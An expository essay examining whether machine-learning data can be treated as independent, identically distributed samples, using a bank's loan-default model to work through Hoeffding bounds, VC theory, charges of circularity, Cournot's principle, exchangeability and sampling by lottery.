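# Can machine-learning data be treated as independent samples from a distribution?

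## What it means to treat data as independent samples

Data points are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all follow the same probability distribution and knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. Most of the mathematical theory of machine learning starts from this assumption. A learning algorithm uses a finite set of examples, such as past loans labeled by whether the borrower repaid, to produce a rule for new cases. The theory gives conditions under which the rule's performance on known cases is a reasonable estimate of its performance on new ones.

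Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, calls the i.i.d. assumption the most standard in the field, but also very limited. Doubts about the assumption are about as old as the theory. Jacob Bernoulli relied on it for his law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many trials settles near the underlying probability. Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not stay constant. Some present-day critics also argue that the usual justification for the assumption is circular.

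### Distributions, independence and exchangeability

A probability distribution, in the simplest case, gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a bent coin, the numbers might be 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. For a loan, an outcome combines what the bank knew about the borrower on the day of lending with whether the borrower later defaulted, and the distribution covers every such combination.

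Two tosses are independent if the probability of each pair of results is the product of the separate probabilities, so two heads with the bent coin have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With more than two tosses, the product rule must hold for every combination of results, and checking the tosses two at a time is not enough. Draws from an urn with five red and five black balls are independent if each ball is put back before the next draw, and the probability of two reds is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the first ball stays out, the draws are not independent, and the probability is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9 because a red first draw leaves four reds among the remaining nine balls.

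Identical distribution is a different matter. A toss of the bent coin followed by a toss of a fair coin gives two independent results with different distributions. The urn without replacement is the opposite case: taken by itself, the second ball is red with probability 1/2, exactly like the first, and yet the two draws are dependent. I.i.d. data meet both conditions, and a single distribution $Q$ then settles the probability of any data set:

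$$\Pr(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n) = Q(z_1) \times Q(z_2) \times \cdots \times Q(z_n).$$

In machine learning, $Q$ is the *data-generating distribution*, which is assumed to be fixed and unknown. Some of the literature, including the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), calls the i.i.d. assumption the "randomness" assumption.

*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, which requires only that every ordering of the same data points be equally probable. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors doesn't change it. Draws from the urn without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Red then black has probability 1/2 × 5/9, and so does black then red. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists both i.i.d. sampling and sampling without replacement among the important special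 cases of exchangeability.

Dependence can also come from a hidden choice that affects all the data. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands tails with probability 0.9. Suppose someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.09, so the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. But the probability of two heads is 0.41, whereas it would be 0.25 if the tosses were independent. A first head makes it more likely that the chosen coin is the one that favors heads, which raises the probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82.

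According to de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then sampled from it independently. Vovk therefore treats exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption as essentially equivalent for infinite data. The equivalence fails for finite data. For example, draws without replacement from an urn that runs out of red balls are exchangeable, but no mixture of i.i.d. sequences reproduces them.

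### The error margin on a bank's loans

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. It trains a model on 8,000 of them to predict which loans will default, then tests it on the other 2,000. The model is wrong on 160 of these, or 8%. The bank wants to know what error rate to expect on future loans.

The bank scores its predictor $h$ on each of the 2,000 held-out loans: 1 if $h$ gets the loan wrong, 0 if it gets it right. Suppose all the loans, past and future, are i.i.d. Seldin (2026) points out in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the scores then behave like repeated tosses of one biased coin, because the bank finished the predictor before consulting these loans. The coin lands on "error" with probability $L(h)$, the probability that $h$ is wrong about a new loan. The bank has seen 160 errors in 2,000 tosses and wants to estimate $L(h)$. The gap between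 the observed error rate of 8% and $L(h)$ is the *generalisation error*.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how often that gap can be large. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, all with expected value $\mu$ (the average under the distribution), and for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\left(\left|\text{observed average} - \mu\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

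The proof starts with the sum of the differences $Z_i - \mu$ between each score and its expected value. The observed average exceeds $\mu$ by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when this sum is at least $n\varepsilon$. For any positive number $\lambda$, that happens exactly when $e^{\lambda \times \text{sum}}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a positive level $c$ with probability at most its expected value divided by $c$. So the probability that the average is too high by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most the expected value of $e^{\lambda \times \text{sum}}$, divided by $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$.

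The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each loan. The proof uses independence to replace the expected value of this product with the product of the expected values. If the scores are dependent, the two can differ, and the proof no longer works. Each factor has an expected value of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because each score is between 0 and 1. Multiplying the $n$ factors gives a bound of $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon}$. Its smallest value is $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$. The same bound holds for an average that is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

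To get a 95% margin, the bank sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 2{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.030.$$

That is about 3 percentage points, and the bank can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate lies between roughly 5% and 11%. The 95% refers to the random draw of the 2,000 loans, since, as Seldin notes, the observed error is random while the true error is fixed. If many banks followed the same procedure, at most about one in twenty would draw a sample for which the true rate fell outside the margin.

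**The bank needs the assumption of identical distribution to interpret $\mu$.** The multiplication step also works for independent scores with different expected values, but the inequality then concerns only the distance between the observed 8% and the average of the 2,000 held-out loans' expected values. The bank can read this average as the error rate on the next loan only if that loan follows the same distribution as the ones in the test.

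Without independence, the average of a large data set can be far from the expected value. In one exercise, Seldin asks students to construct identically distributed scores whose average always misses the expected value by at least one half. One solution is to toss a fair coin once, score it 0 or 1, and copy the score 2,000 times. Each score has expected value 1/2, but the average is always 0 or 1. The 2,000 rows contain only as much information as one toss, and adding more copies would not bring the average closer to 1/2.

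### Choosing a rule from a class

The 3-point margin holds for a single rule that was fixed before the test. Training is different because the algorithm uses the 8,000 loans to choose a rule from a set called its *hypothesis class*. A very simple class would contain all rules of the form "predict default if debt exceeds $t$ times income". The most direct way to choose is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data.

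A rule chosen for its low training error owes part of that result to luck, so its training error tends to understate its true error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes an extreme case, a rule that memorises the label of every training example and gives one fixed answer everywhere else. The rule makes no errors on the training data. In the paper's example, where the two labels are equally common, it is wrong on half of all new cases, which is no better than guessing.

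If the class contains a finite number $M$ of rules, the margin is easy to correct. The probability that at least one of the $M$ records is misleading is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so $\ln(2/0.05)$ in the margin becomes $\ln(2M/0.05)$. If the bank compares 100 finished predictors on its 2,000 held-out loans and keeps the best, its margin grows from 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points. With a million predictors, it would be 6.6 points. Seldin stresses that once someone has used data to choose between predictors, the winner's error on those data is no longer an unbiased estimate, even if the data are called a "test set".

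The debt-to-income class has infinitely many rules, one for each $t$, so this formula doesn't apply to it. But on any actual set of loans, many of those rules give identical labels. If 8,000 loans all have different debt-to-income ratios, moving $t$ across the whole scale labels them in only 8,001 of the $2^{8000}$ possible ways. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who helped found this theory in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, turned this observation into a general measure of how rich a hypothesis class is. The measure, called the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

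The debt-to-income class has VC dimension 1. A suitable $t$ can give any single loan either label, but with two loans, no $t$ labels the one with the lower ratio "default" and the one with the higher ratio "repay". The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of $k$ numerical attributes with a cut-off has VC dimension $k+1$, so with five borrower attributes the VC dimension is 6. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ points in at most $n^d + 1$ ways, which for large $n$ is a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ possible labelings.

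This leads to the standard generalisation guarantee of learning theory. In words: with high probability, *every* rule in the class has a true error no greater than its training error plus a margin, and the margin grows with the VC dimension and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Since the guarantee covers all the rules at once, it covers whichever one the algorithm picks, however it picks it. In the version that Seldin proves, the margin at 95% confidence is

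$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\ln\!\left(2\left((2n)^{d}+1\right)/0.05\right)}{n}}.$$

The proof uses an imaginary second sample of 8,000 loans from the same distribution. If some rule's training error is far below its true error, there is a good chance that it is also well below the rule's error on the imaginary loans. Because all 16,000 loans are i.i.d., pooling them and splitting the pool in half at random would not change any of the probabilities. The class can produce only a limited number of labellings of the pool. For each labelling, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement bounds the probability that the error rates on the two halves differ widely, and adding up these bounds covers the whole class.

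For 8,000 training loans and a VC dimension of 6, the resulting margin is about 25 percentage points, and narrowing it to 3 points would take close to 800,000 loans. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf acknowledge that such bounds are often loose because the VC dimension does not take the particular distribution into account. Seldin warns that for models with billions of parameters, the amount of selection can easily be too great for the amount of data. A bank would get a much more useful figure from its 2,000 held-out loans. The uniform bound matters more in theory, where it establishes that empirical risk minimisation approaches the best rule in its class as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

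### From seen loans to unseen ones

Both guarantees extend from cases the bank has seen to cases it has not, and they hold for any data-generating distribution. The 3-point margin depends on the number of held-out loans and the chosen level of confidence, not on how common defaults are or whether the model is a neural network or a rule of thumb. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with standard statistics, where the analyst usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family and estimates its parameters. Learning theory makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the examples are independent and that the distribution does not change over time.

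Machine-learning texts differ on how demanding the i.i.d. assumption is. von Luxburg and Schölkopf call independence a "rather strong assumption". They think it is safe for a collection of handwritten digits from many different writers, but heavily violated in drug discovery, where the compounds with known properties are the ones that researchers selected for expensive laboratory tests. *Lecture notes* (2026), on the theory of neural networks, describes the i.i.d. assumption as reasonable and equates it with working on a clean, well-curated data set, with no repeated samples and no irrelevant examples, such as toads among cats and dogs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by contrast, describes an i.i.d. sample of voters as the result of repeatedly selecting a voter uniformly at random from the entire reference population. This is a much stronger requirement than cleaning,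 because a bank that deletes every duplicate from its records still has data only on the loans it made.

Ordinary lending can break the assumption in at least two ways. Several of the loans may have gone to members of one household, so their outcomes are not independent. Or a recession may begin after the records end, so that later borrowers follow a different distribution from the past ones. In both cases the bank would still count 160 errors in 2,000 loans, and the formula would still give a margin of 3 percentage points.

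## Asking what justifies the assumption, and where the reasoning turns circular

The bank's margin of 3 percentage points holds if its loans are i.i.d., but the calculation doesn't test whether they are. Robert Williamson (2024) argued in a talk, *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning*, that the usual justification for this assumption is circular. Learning theory relies on independence to get from individual data points to the distribution behind them, but independence is defined in terms of that distribution, which he called "the very thing that it is used to justify".

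Williamson, who works on the theory of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, compares the phrase "drawn iid" to a spell because researchers who say it no longer feel obliged to ask how the data came about. Yet a lot of machine-learning data are convenience samples, collected because they were easy to get.

### Drawing from a distribution

Williamson is also bothered by the word "drawn". The phrase "drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution" is everywhere in the field, but according to him no statistics text gives a complete mathematical description of how one draws. An earlier paper, *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2022), suggests that the nearest thing to a description is an indirect one, in which the world produces the data so that the law of large numbers holds and the observed frequencies approach the distribution that the theory started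 with. This describes what a long series of draws would look like, but doesn't explain how anyone makes a draw.

A computer program that simulates draws from a distribution doesn't explain what a draw is, because it starts with one. To simulate a loan that defaults with probability 0.08, the program first draws a random number between 0 and 1, then returns "default" if the number is below 0.08. The standard mathematical foundation of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, doesn't explain it either. It assigns probabilities to parts of a set of possible outcomes, but it has no step that picks one of the outcomes. When someone draws from an urn, a hand does the picking. The bank's data came from people applying for loans and loan officers approving some of them, so "drawn" is a metaphor there, and someone has to explain why it fits.

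### Independence depends on the probabilities

Derr and Williamson also point out that nobody can find independence by inspecting the events themselves. Consider one throw of a die and two events, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Both happen only when the die shows a 2. With a fair die, each event has probability 1/3, so the product is 1/9, but a 2 has probability 1/6. The events are dependent. Now load the die so that the faces 1 to 4 have probability 1/4 each and the other two never come up. Each event has probability 1/2, the product is 1/4, and the probability of a 2 is also 1/4. The same two events are now independent. (The loaded die in the preprint, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 for the first three faces, doesn't satisfy the product rule: the product is 1/3 and the probability of a 2 is 1/6.)

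The two events share a face in both cases, and only the probabilities have changed. The product rule is a condition on numbers, and it can hold for events that plainly overlap. Abraham de Moivre wrote in 1738 that events are independent when they have "no connexion" with each other, which makes independence sound like something one could discover by studying the events alone. The bank cannot settle whether two loans are independent just by reading their files closely. Facts about the borrowers matter through their effect on the probabilities, as when two borrowers share a household and one default makes the other more likely.

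### The order of definition

Williamson's sentence combines three complaints that are better kept apart. They concern how the theory defines its terms, how anyone could justify the assumption, and what probabilities mean.

The charge of circularity fails as a complaint about definitions. A definition is circular if tracing it back leads to the word being defined. Learning theory defines a distribution without mentioning independence, then defines independence as a property that only some distributions over sequences have. There is nothing wrong with then using independence to learn about a distribution. Similarly, a surveyor can define a right angle as the angle between the short sides of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, then use right angles to calculate lengths she can't measure with a tape.

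Defining probability as the long-run frequency in *independent* trials is circular, because independence is itself defined in terms of probability. Aris Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, counts circularity among the standard charges against the frequency view of probability. He answers in part that a statistical model is a purely mathematical object, which follows from Kolmogorov's axioms and needs no interpretation of the word "probability". That removes the circularity, but Derr and Williamson object that, for the same reason, Kolmogorov's independence has no fixed meaning outside mathematics. They prefer the approach of Richard von Mises, who defined independence through the frequencies in a sequence of outcomes.

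### Knowing that the data are independent

The complaint about justification is more serious. The bank's 2,000 scores are a good guide to its model's error rate if they are i.i.d. But independence is a property of the joint distribution of all 2,000 scores, and the bank may have no evidence about that distribution except the scores themselves.

Any joint distribution, with or without independence, breaks up into a chain of factors:

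$$\Pr(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = \Pr(z_1) \times \Pr(z_2 \mid z_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(z_n \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{n-1}).$$

The last factor is the probability of the final score given the entire history before it. The bank has seen that history once, so it has only one observation from which to estimate this factor, and the same goes for the others. The i.i.d. assumption replaces every factor with the same distribution $Q$, so one observation of a long sequence becomes 2,000 observations from $Q$. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the related point that the i.i.d. assumption ensures there is a well-defined distribution to infer.

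Suppose a loan model's error rate is 5.3% in a good year for the economy and 10.7% in a bad one, the two kinds of year are equally likely, and errors on different loans are independent once the kind of year is fixed. All 2,000 held-out loans come from one year. Before anyone knows which kind of year it is, each score has the same expected value, 8%, but the scores are dependent because the same year affects them all. No analysis of these 2,000 scores can reveal the dependence, because in either kind of year they look exactly like independent tosses of a single coin. A bank that tests its model in a good year will count about 106 errors, report an error rate of about 5.3% with a margin of error, and see about twice that rate in the next bad year.

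Textbooks often cover the assumption in a few sentences. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the data-generating distribution as "unknown (and unknowable)", then explains independence as unbiased collection and a data set that sufficiently represents the entire distribution. Neither property is the same as independence, and nobody could directly compare a data set with an unknowable distribution. The book's advice on identical distribution is more practical. Photographs of cars satisfy the assumption if they all date from a short period, but not if they span several decades, because car models change. Loans from a single year also come closer to being identically distributed, but their outcomes all depend on that year's economy.

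Removing repeated samples, as *Lecture notes* suggests, can also make a data set less like an i.i.d. sample. Removal makes sense if someone has copied a record by mistake, but independent draws also produce repeats. Among 23 people whose birthdays are independent and spread evenly over the year, at least two share a birthday more often than not.

The reasoning is not completely circular, because one can learn something about independence without knowing $Q$. If a lottery picked the loans, the way the lottery works is a reason to believe in independence. The data can also count against the assumption. I.i.d. data make all orders equally probable, and there are more than $10^{200}$ ways to place 160 errors among 2,000 loans. If all 160 errors fell among the last 160 loans in the test file, that would be strong evidence against the assumption, whatever the true error rate. But the data can only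 refute the assumption, not establish it, so where no lottery chose the loans, the rest of the support has to come from knowledge of lending, such as who applied, when they applied and what they had in common.

### From probabilities to frequencies

Even if the bank had good grounds for assuming independence, it would still have only a statement about probabilities. By the strong law of large numbers, the observed error rate on i.i.d. loans converges to $L(h)$ "with probability one". Using this law to explain what a probability of 8% means in practice is therefore circular, because the explanation itself refers to probability.

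Applying the mathematics to actual loans requires an additional rule. The traditional one is *Cournot's principle*, which holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Bruno Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, finds the principle in Jacob Bernoulli's book of 1713. He thinks Augustin Cournot was the first to make explicit, in 1843, that all of probability's power to predict comes from it. Kolmogorov included a version in his 1933 book as "Principle B". As translated in *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), it holds that if the probability of an event is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not occur when the experiment takes place only once. According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), some authors began using Cournot's name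 for the principle after the Second World War, especially when they regarded it as the only way to give a probability model empirical meaning.

Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the observed error rate is off by 5 points or more is $2e^{-10}$, about 1 in 11,000. If the bank regards that as very small, the principle allows it to assume that such a miss will not happen. The words "singled out in advance" are essential. If the true error rate is 8%, the exact sequence of 2,000 scores that the bank observed had a probability of about $10^{-242}$. Some sequence had to occur, and the principle does not rule this one out because nobody had specified it beforehand.

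*External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) holds that Cournot's principle became superfluous once Kolmogorov had proved the strong law. *Generalization of the Born rule* (2008) rejects this kind of reasoning, correctly pointing out that a limit alone does not determine how many trials are enough. A sequence can begin with a million errors in a row and still converge to 8%, so convergence alone rules out nothing that the bank could ever observe. The strong law also allows for sequences that don't converge. They have probability zero, but ignoring them for that reason already applies Cournot's principle.

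In the classical theory of dice and cards, where all outcomes are equally probable, the product rule follows from counting. A die with $k$ faces has $k^n$ possible results in $n$ throws, each with probability $1/k^n$. Galvan explains that the rule cannot be deduced in Kolmogorov's theory, because the right distribution for one throw does not determine the distribution for $n$ throws. He therefore writes the product rule, and with it independence, into Cournot's principle itself. In his version, a distribution $P$ governs an experiment if there is a level of probability below 1 such that, for every $n$, any event whose probability under the product of $n$ copies of $P$ is at least that level is practically certain to happen in $n$ repetitions.

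Galvan then proves that at most one distribution can govern an experiment. Suppose two did, one giving an error rate of 8% and the other 11%. In a long enough run, the observed error frequency would be practically certain to be near 8% and also practically certain to be near 11%, which is impossible. He admits that strict independence for any number of trials is "arguably an idealization".

He defines an event as "practically certain" if it happens nearly every time in a long series of trials, so his account still relies on frequencies. The principle narrows the problem of interpreting probability to the single case of near-certainty, but does not solve it. Any probability model has this difficulty, including models in which the loans depend on one another, so it gives the bank no particular reason to distrust independence.

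### A proof of circularity

According to Theorem 5 in Kim and Kang's *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026), relying on the i.i.d. assumption leads to "epistemic circularity" when the learning target is the true probability itself. They call this circular because the derivation showing that a machine has learned its target needs a general claim about that target as a premise.

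The setting is *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives i.i.d. examples from a distribution $D$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it must produce a rule $g$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$, where the error is the probability that $g$ disagrees with the correct labelling $f$ on a new example:

$$\mathrm{err}(g) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\left[g(z) \neq f(z)\right].$$

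Kim and Kang apply this to an unusual target. Take the examples to be days. The machine has to learn the true probability of rain on each day, given everything that has happened so far, and not merely whether it rains. Suppose that this probability is always either 0.3 or 0.5. Let $f$ be 1 on the days when it is 0.3 and 0 on the other days, and let $g$ be 1 on the days when the machine's own estimate is 0.3. The proof connects three statements:

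- A: the samples of the true probability are i.i.d.
- B: $f$ is PAC learnable.
- C: the machine can compute the error of $g$.

They argue that if the samples are i.i.d., the concept is learnable by the premises of PAC learning, and that a learnable concept has a computable error by definition. They then argue that having a computable error is equivalent to having i.i.d. samples. Counting the machine's errors requires knowing on which days the true probability of rain was 0.3, and the weather doesn't settle that, since it can rain on both a 0.3 day and a 0.5 day. In their view, the i.i.d. assumption fills this gap by placing all the samples on days with the same probability. But sorting the days by probability is what the machine was supposed to learn, so the reasoning is circular.

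Two of these steps look weak. The paper's definition of PAC learning requires the error to be small with high probability, but it does not require the learner to be able to compute the error. In ordinary learning theory the learner cannot compute it, because $D$ is unknown. Identically distributed samples also do not all have to take the same value. If every day independently has a 60% chance of being a 0.3 day, the values are i.i.d. and still vary.

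If the weather itself is i.i.d., the probability of rain is the same every day, whatever happened before. The assumption therefore includes a claim about the target that no finite record could prove. But it does not specify the probability, so data are still needed to choose between 0.3 and 0.5. Kim and Kang respond that the PAC bound holds whatever the record contains, so the record contributes nothing to the bound's justification. That is true of the general inequality, but the bank's conclusion, an error rate between 5% and 11%, depends on the 160 errors.

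The theorem is also limited in scope, because the usual guarantee concerns low error rather than true probabilities. The bank can score its model using its records of whether each borrower in the test defaulted. It doesn't need to know the borrower's true probability of default, so it avoids the obstacle in the proof, which is that nobody can check an estimate against the truth. The bank still needs the i.i.d. assumption to extend the result from these loans to future ones, but that problem existed before the theorem. Kim and Kang themselves acknowledge the "immense practical utility" of PAC learning for working out how many examples a learner needs.

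As a positive example, Kim and Kang imagine a finite "ideal corpus" of every sentence that any group of people has used up to some date, and define the true probability of a sentence by counting within it. A machine that has the whole corpus can compute this probability exactly, without assuming independence. The equivalent for the bank would be a complete ledger of loans, each already repaid or in default, where the "probability" of default is just the proportion of defaults and there is nothing left to predict. Kim and Kang leave the probability of a sentence that nobody has used yet as an open problem, and they note that a real machine has only a sample of the corpus.

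Their standard for learning makes it hard to see how the example could have been different. By their definition, a machine has learned a probability only if it can derive from axioms, definitions and recorded data that its estimates converge to the truth. The premises cannot include general assumptions about the data. A target that depends on unrecorded cases can hardly meet that standard, with or without the i.i.d. assumption.

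### Conditional guarantees and Hume's problem

Defenders of learning theory can reply that its theorems are conditional. Hoeffding's inequality applies *if* the scores are independent, and a mathematician can prove it without claiming that any actual loans are independent. Seldin treats the guarantees this way and points out that acting on a prediction can itself break the condition. Past data may be good enough to predict congestion on a network link, but the predictions are no longer valid once an operator uses them to reroute traffic. A bank that turns down applicants because of its model similarly changes its pool of borrowers.

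This reply defends the theorem but does not justify the bank's use of it. When the bank reports an error rate between 5% and 11% to its regulator, it states the theorem's conclusion without the "if". It therefore needs a reason to think that new loans will resemble old ones, and the search for such a reason leads to David Hume's problem of induction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot show that inference from past to future will succeed, because it could fail without contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because an appeal to past success already relies on inference from past to future.

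The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, look like a mathematical version of the first half of the fork. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories. A prediction method must specify a prediction for each of the 7 possible earlier records (one empty, two of one day, four of two days), so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible methods. Every method is right on all three mornings in exactly one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on none in one history. If all 8 histories are weighted equally, every method is wrong half the time on average.

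This result comes from treating all histories as equally probable. That assumes each morning is an independent toss of a fair coin, so the past is no guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant that assumption. They still accept the weaker conclusion that every method using data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

The theorems also have a version for classification, in which the examples are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. When all such distributions are weighted equally, every method is still wrong half the time, on average, on cases outside its training data. So even a bank that could prove its loans were i.i.d. would also need to restrict the rules that its algorithm considers.

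Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that standard algorithms already allow for this, because they take a hypothesis class as an input along with the data and can be justified relative to that class. For a class of $M$ rules and $n$ i.i.d. examples, the rule with the fewest training errors has an expected error at most $\sqrt{\ln M/(2n)}$ above that of the best rule in the class. With 1,000 rules and 8,000 loans, this is about 2.1 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in the class. This is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm, whatever distribution generates the data.

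It depends on the i.i.d. assumption, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald think one can relax this to stationarity (roughly, probabilities that stay the same over time) "but not much beyond". They accept that the assumption needs its own justification, that this justification will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and that the regress ends in Hume's original problem.

They do draw on an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that narrows the problem. Sober argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The bank only has to assume that next year's loans will follow the same distribution as the ones it tested, and it can look into that by asking whether its lending criteria, its customers or interest rates have changed. The answers will themselves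 rest on induction, but so does every empirical prediction. Hume's problem therefore gives the bank no reason to doubt the i.i.d. assumption in particular, though facts about its loans might.

### Replacing the distribution with a judgement about order

De Finetti's theorem offers a way to remove the unknown distribution from the premises altogether. In the form that Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, gives, it applies to any infinite exchangeable sequence of the kinds of data that occur in practice. For the first $n$ data points it implies that

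$$\Pr(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = \int Q(z_1) \times \cdots \times Q(z_n) \; \mu(dQ),$$

where $\mu$ is a set of weights over possible distributions $Q$. Suppose an analyst judges the loans to be exchangeable, however many there may be. Her probabilities then have this form. She doesn't have to believe that a true $Q$ exists, and she doesn't have to infer independence from the data. Both come out of a symmetry in her own judgements.

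She can still learn from experience. If her weights are spread evenly over all error rates from 0 to 100%, her probability that the model gets the first loan wrong is 50%. After 160 errors in 2,000 loans, her probability of an error on the next one is $(160 + 1)/(2{,}000 + 2)$, or about 8%. But if she had put all her weight on an error rate of exactly 50%, which is the oatmeal average again, her judgement would also be exchangeable, and she would stay at 50% however long the record. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the observation that some uniform weightings make learning impossible back to George Boole in 1854.

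The judgement of exchangeability also needs justification. Vovk remarks that exchangeability is easy to achieve in practice, because one can put the data in random order. But the bank can shuffle only the loans it already has, and it needs next year's loan to be interchangeable with those, which it won't be if a recession is coming.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't make the assumption any weaker, either. Vovk shows that for infinite sequences, the same tests count against exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption at the same significance levels, though the two assumptions can differ greatly for finite sequences. An analyst who assumes exchangeability instead of i.i.d. data is therefore making a claim that has the same observable consequences and needs as much support. But exchangeability is easier to assess. It is hard to know how to begin judging whether loans are independent draws from an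 unknown distribution, but an experienced loan officer can say something useful about whether there is any reason to treat one group of loans differently from another.

### Useful but false

Another defence concedes that the i.i.d. assumption is false of most data and compares it to a frictionless surface in physics. Spanos describes a statistical model as an idealised mechanism that could have produced the data, and the model is tested by whether the data look typical of that mechanism. An analyst can simulate the mechanism, check whether the results show the same regularities as the real data, and test each assumption separately. If she finds dependence, she can choose a model that includes it. Spanos credits the approach to Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 urged statisticians to ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?", and to test the answer afterwards.

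This is a good answer to the charge that statisticians accept independence on faith. It is weaker in the example of good and bad years, because the 2,000 scores would pass every such test. A physicist can ignore friction when she has reason to think it is small and knows that a little friction has only a small effect, but a small departure from independence can have a very large effect. The correlation between any two scores in the example is only about 0.01. When $n$ scores all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be under independence. For the bank's 2,000 loans that factor is about 21, so they provide less evidence about the average error rate over good and bad years than 100 independent loans would. A million loans from the same year would provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, yet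 the formula from Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions...*, object to the idealisation itself. They argue that talk of true probabilities can mislead, and can hide the choices people make and the goals they pursue when building a machine-learning system. They recommend dropping data-generating distributions for social data and working directly with the relevant populations, which they claim would leave classical learning theory almost unchanged. If they are right about that, the usefulness of the theorems is not a reason to assume a distribution, because nearly all of them would also hold for the bank's actual list of past and future loans.

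## Checking how the data were collected

An actual list of cases has a big advantage over an unknown distribution, because someone can find out how the data were chosen from the list. Suppose the bank's 2,000 test loans come from an archive of a million closed loans, none of which it used for training. How well the 2,000 represent the million depends on how they were picked. The bank can investigate that without knowing the error rate it wants to estimate, so this is the main way to avoid the circularity in the usual justification.

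### What a lottery does

Suppose the bank picks a random number between 1 and 1,000,000 and scores its model on the loan with that number. It does this 2,000 times, with the whole archive available each time. The scores are i.i.d. because each pick is equally likely to land on any loan and no pick affects another. The data-generating distribution is the uniform distribution over the archive. If the model is wrong on 80,000 of the million loans, $L(h)$ is 8%.

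When a random number generator picks 2,000 loans from a bank's archive of a million, the picks are independent even if the borrowers are related. Two members of a household may have defaulted for the same reason, but picking one of them doesn't make the generator more likely to pick the other. The sample will also include loans from good and bad years in roughly the right proportions, as long as the archive covers both. If the generator never picks the same loan twice, the picks are exchangeable instead of independent, but this makes almost no difference when the sample is such a small part of the archive. However, the sample can't include loans that the bank hasn't made yet.

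Greenland (2021), in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*, argues that only physically blocking all causal effects on selection can justify the whole independence assumption deductively. In his example, someone throws a coin against a wall and then steps back, so that even a magician can't control how it lands. Without such blocking, he thinks independence is only a subjective judgment of exchangeability. Justifying that judgment requires detailed knowledge that nothing affected both which cases were selected and their outcomes.

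Now suppose branch managers choose the 2,000 loans and prefer files with complete paperwork. If the model makes more mistakes on borrowers with patchy paperwork, the test will underestimate its error rate. The bank can correct for this by giving the patchy files more weight, if it knows how common they are in the archive. The correction works only if, among files with equally complete paperwork, the managers' choices are unrelated to the model's errors.

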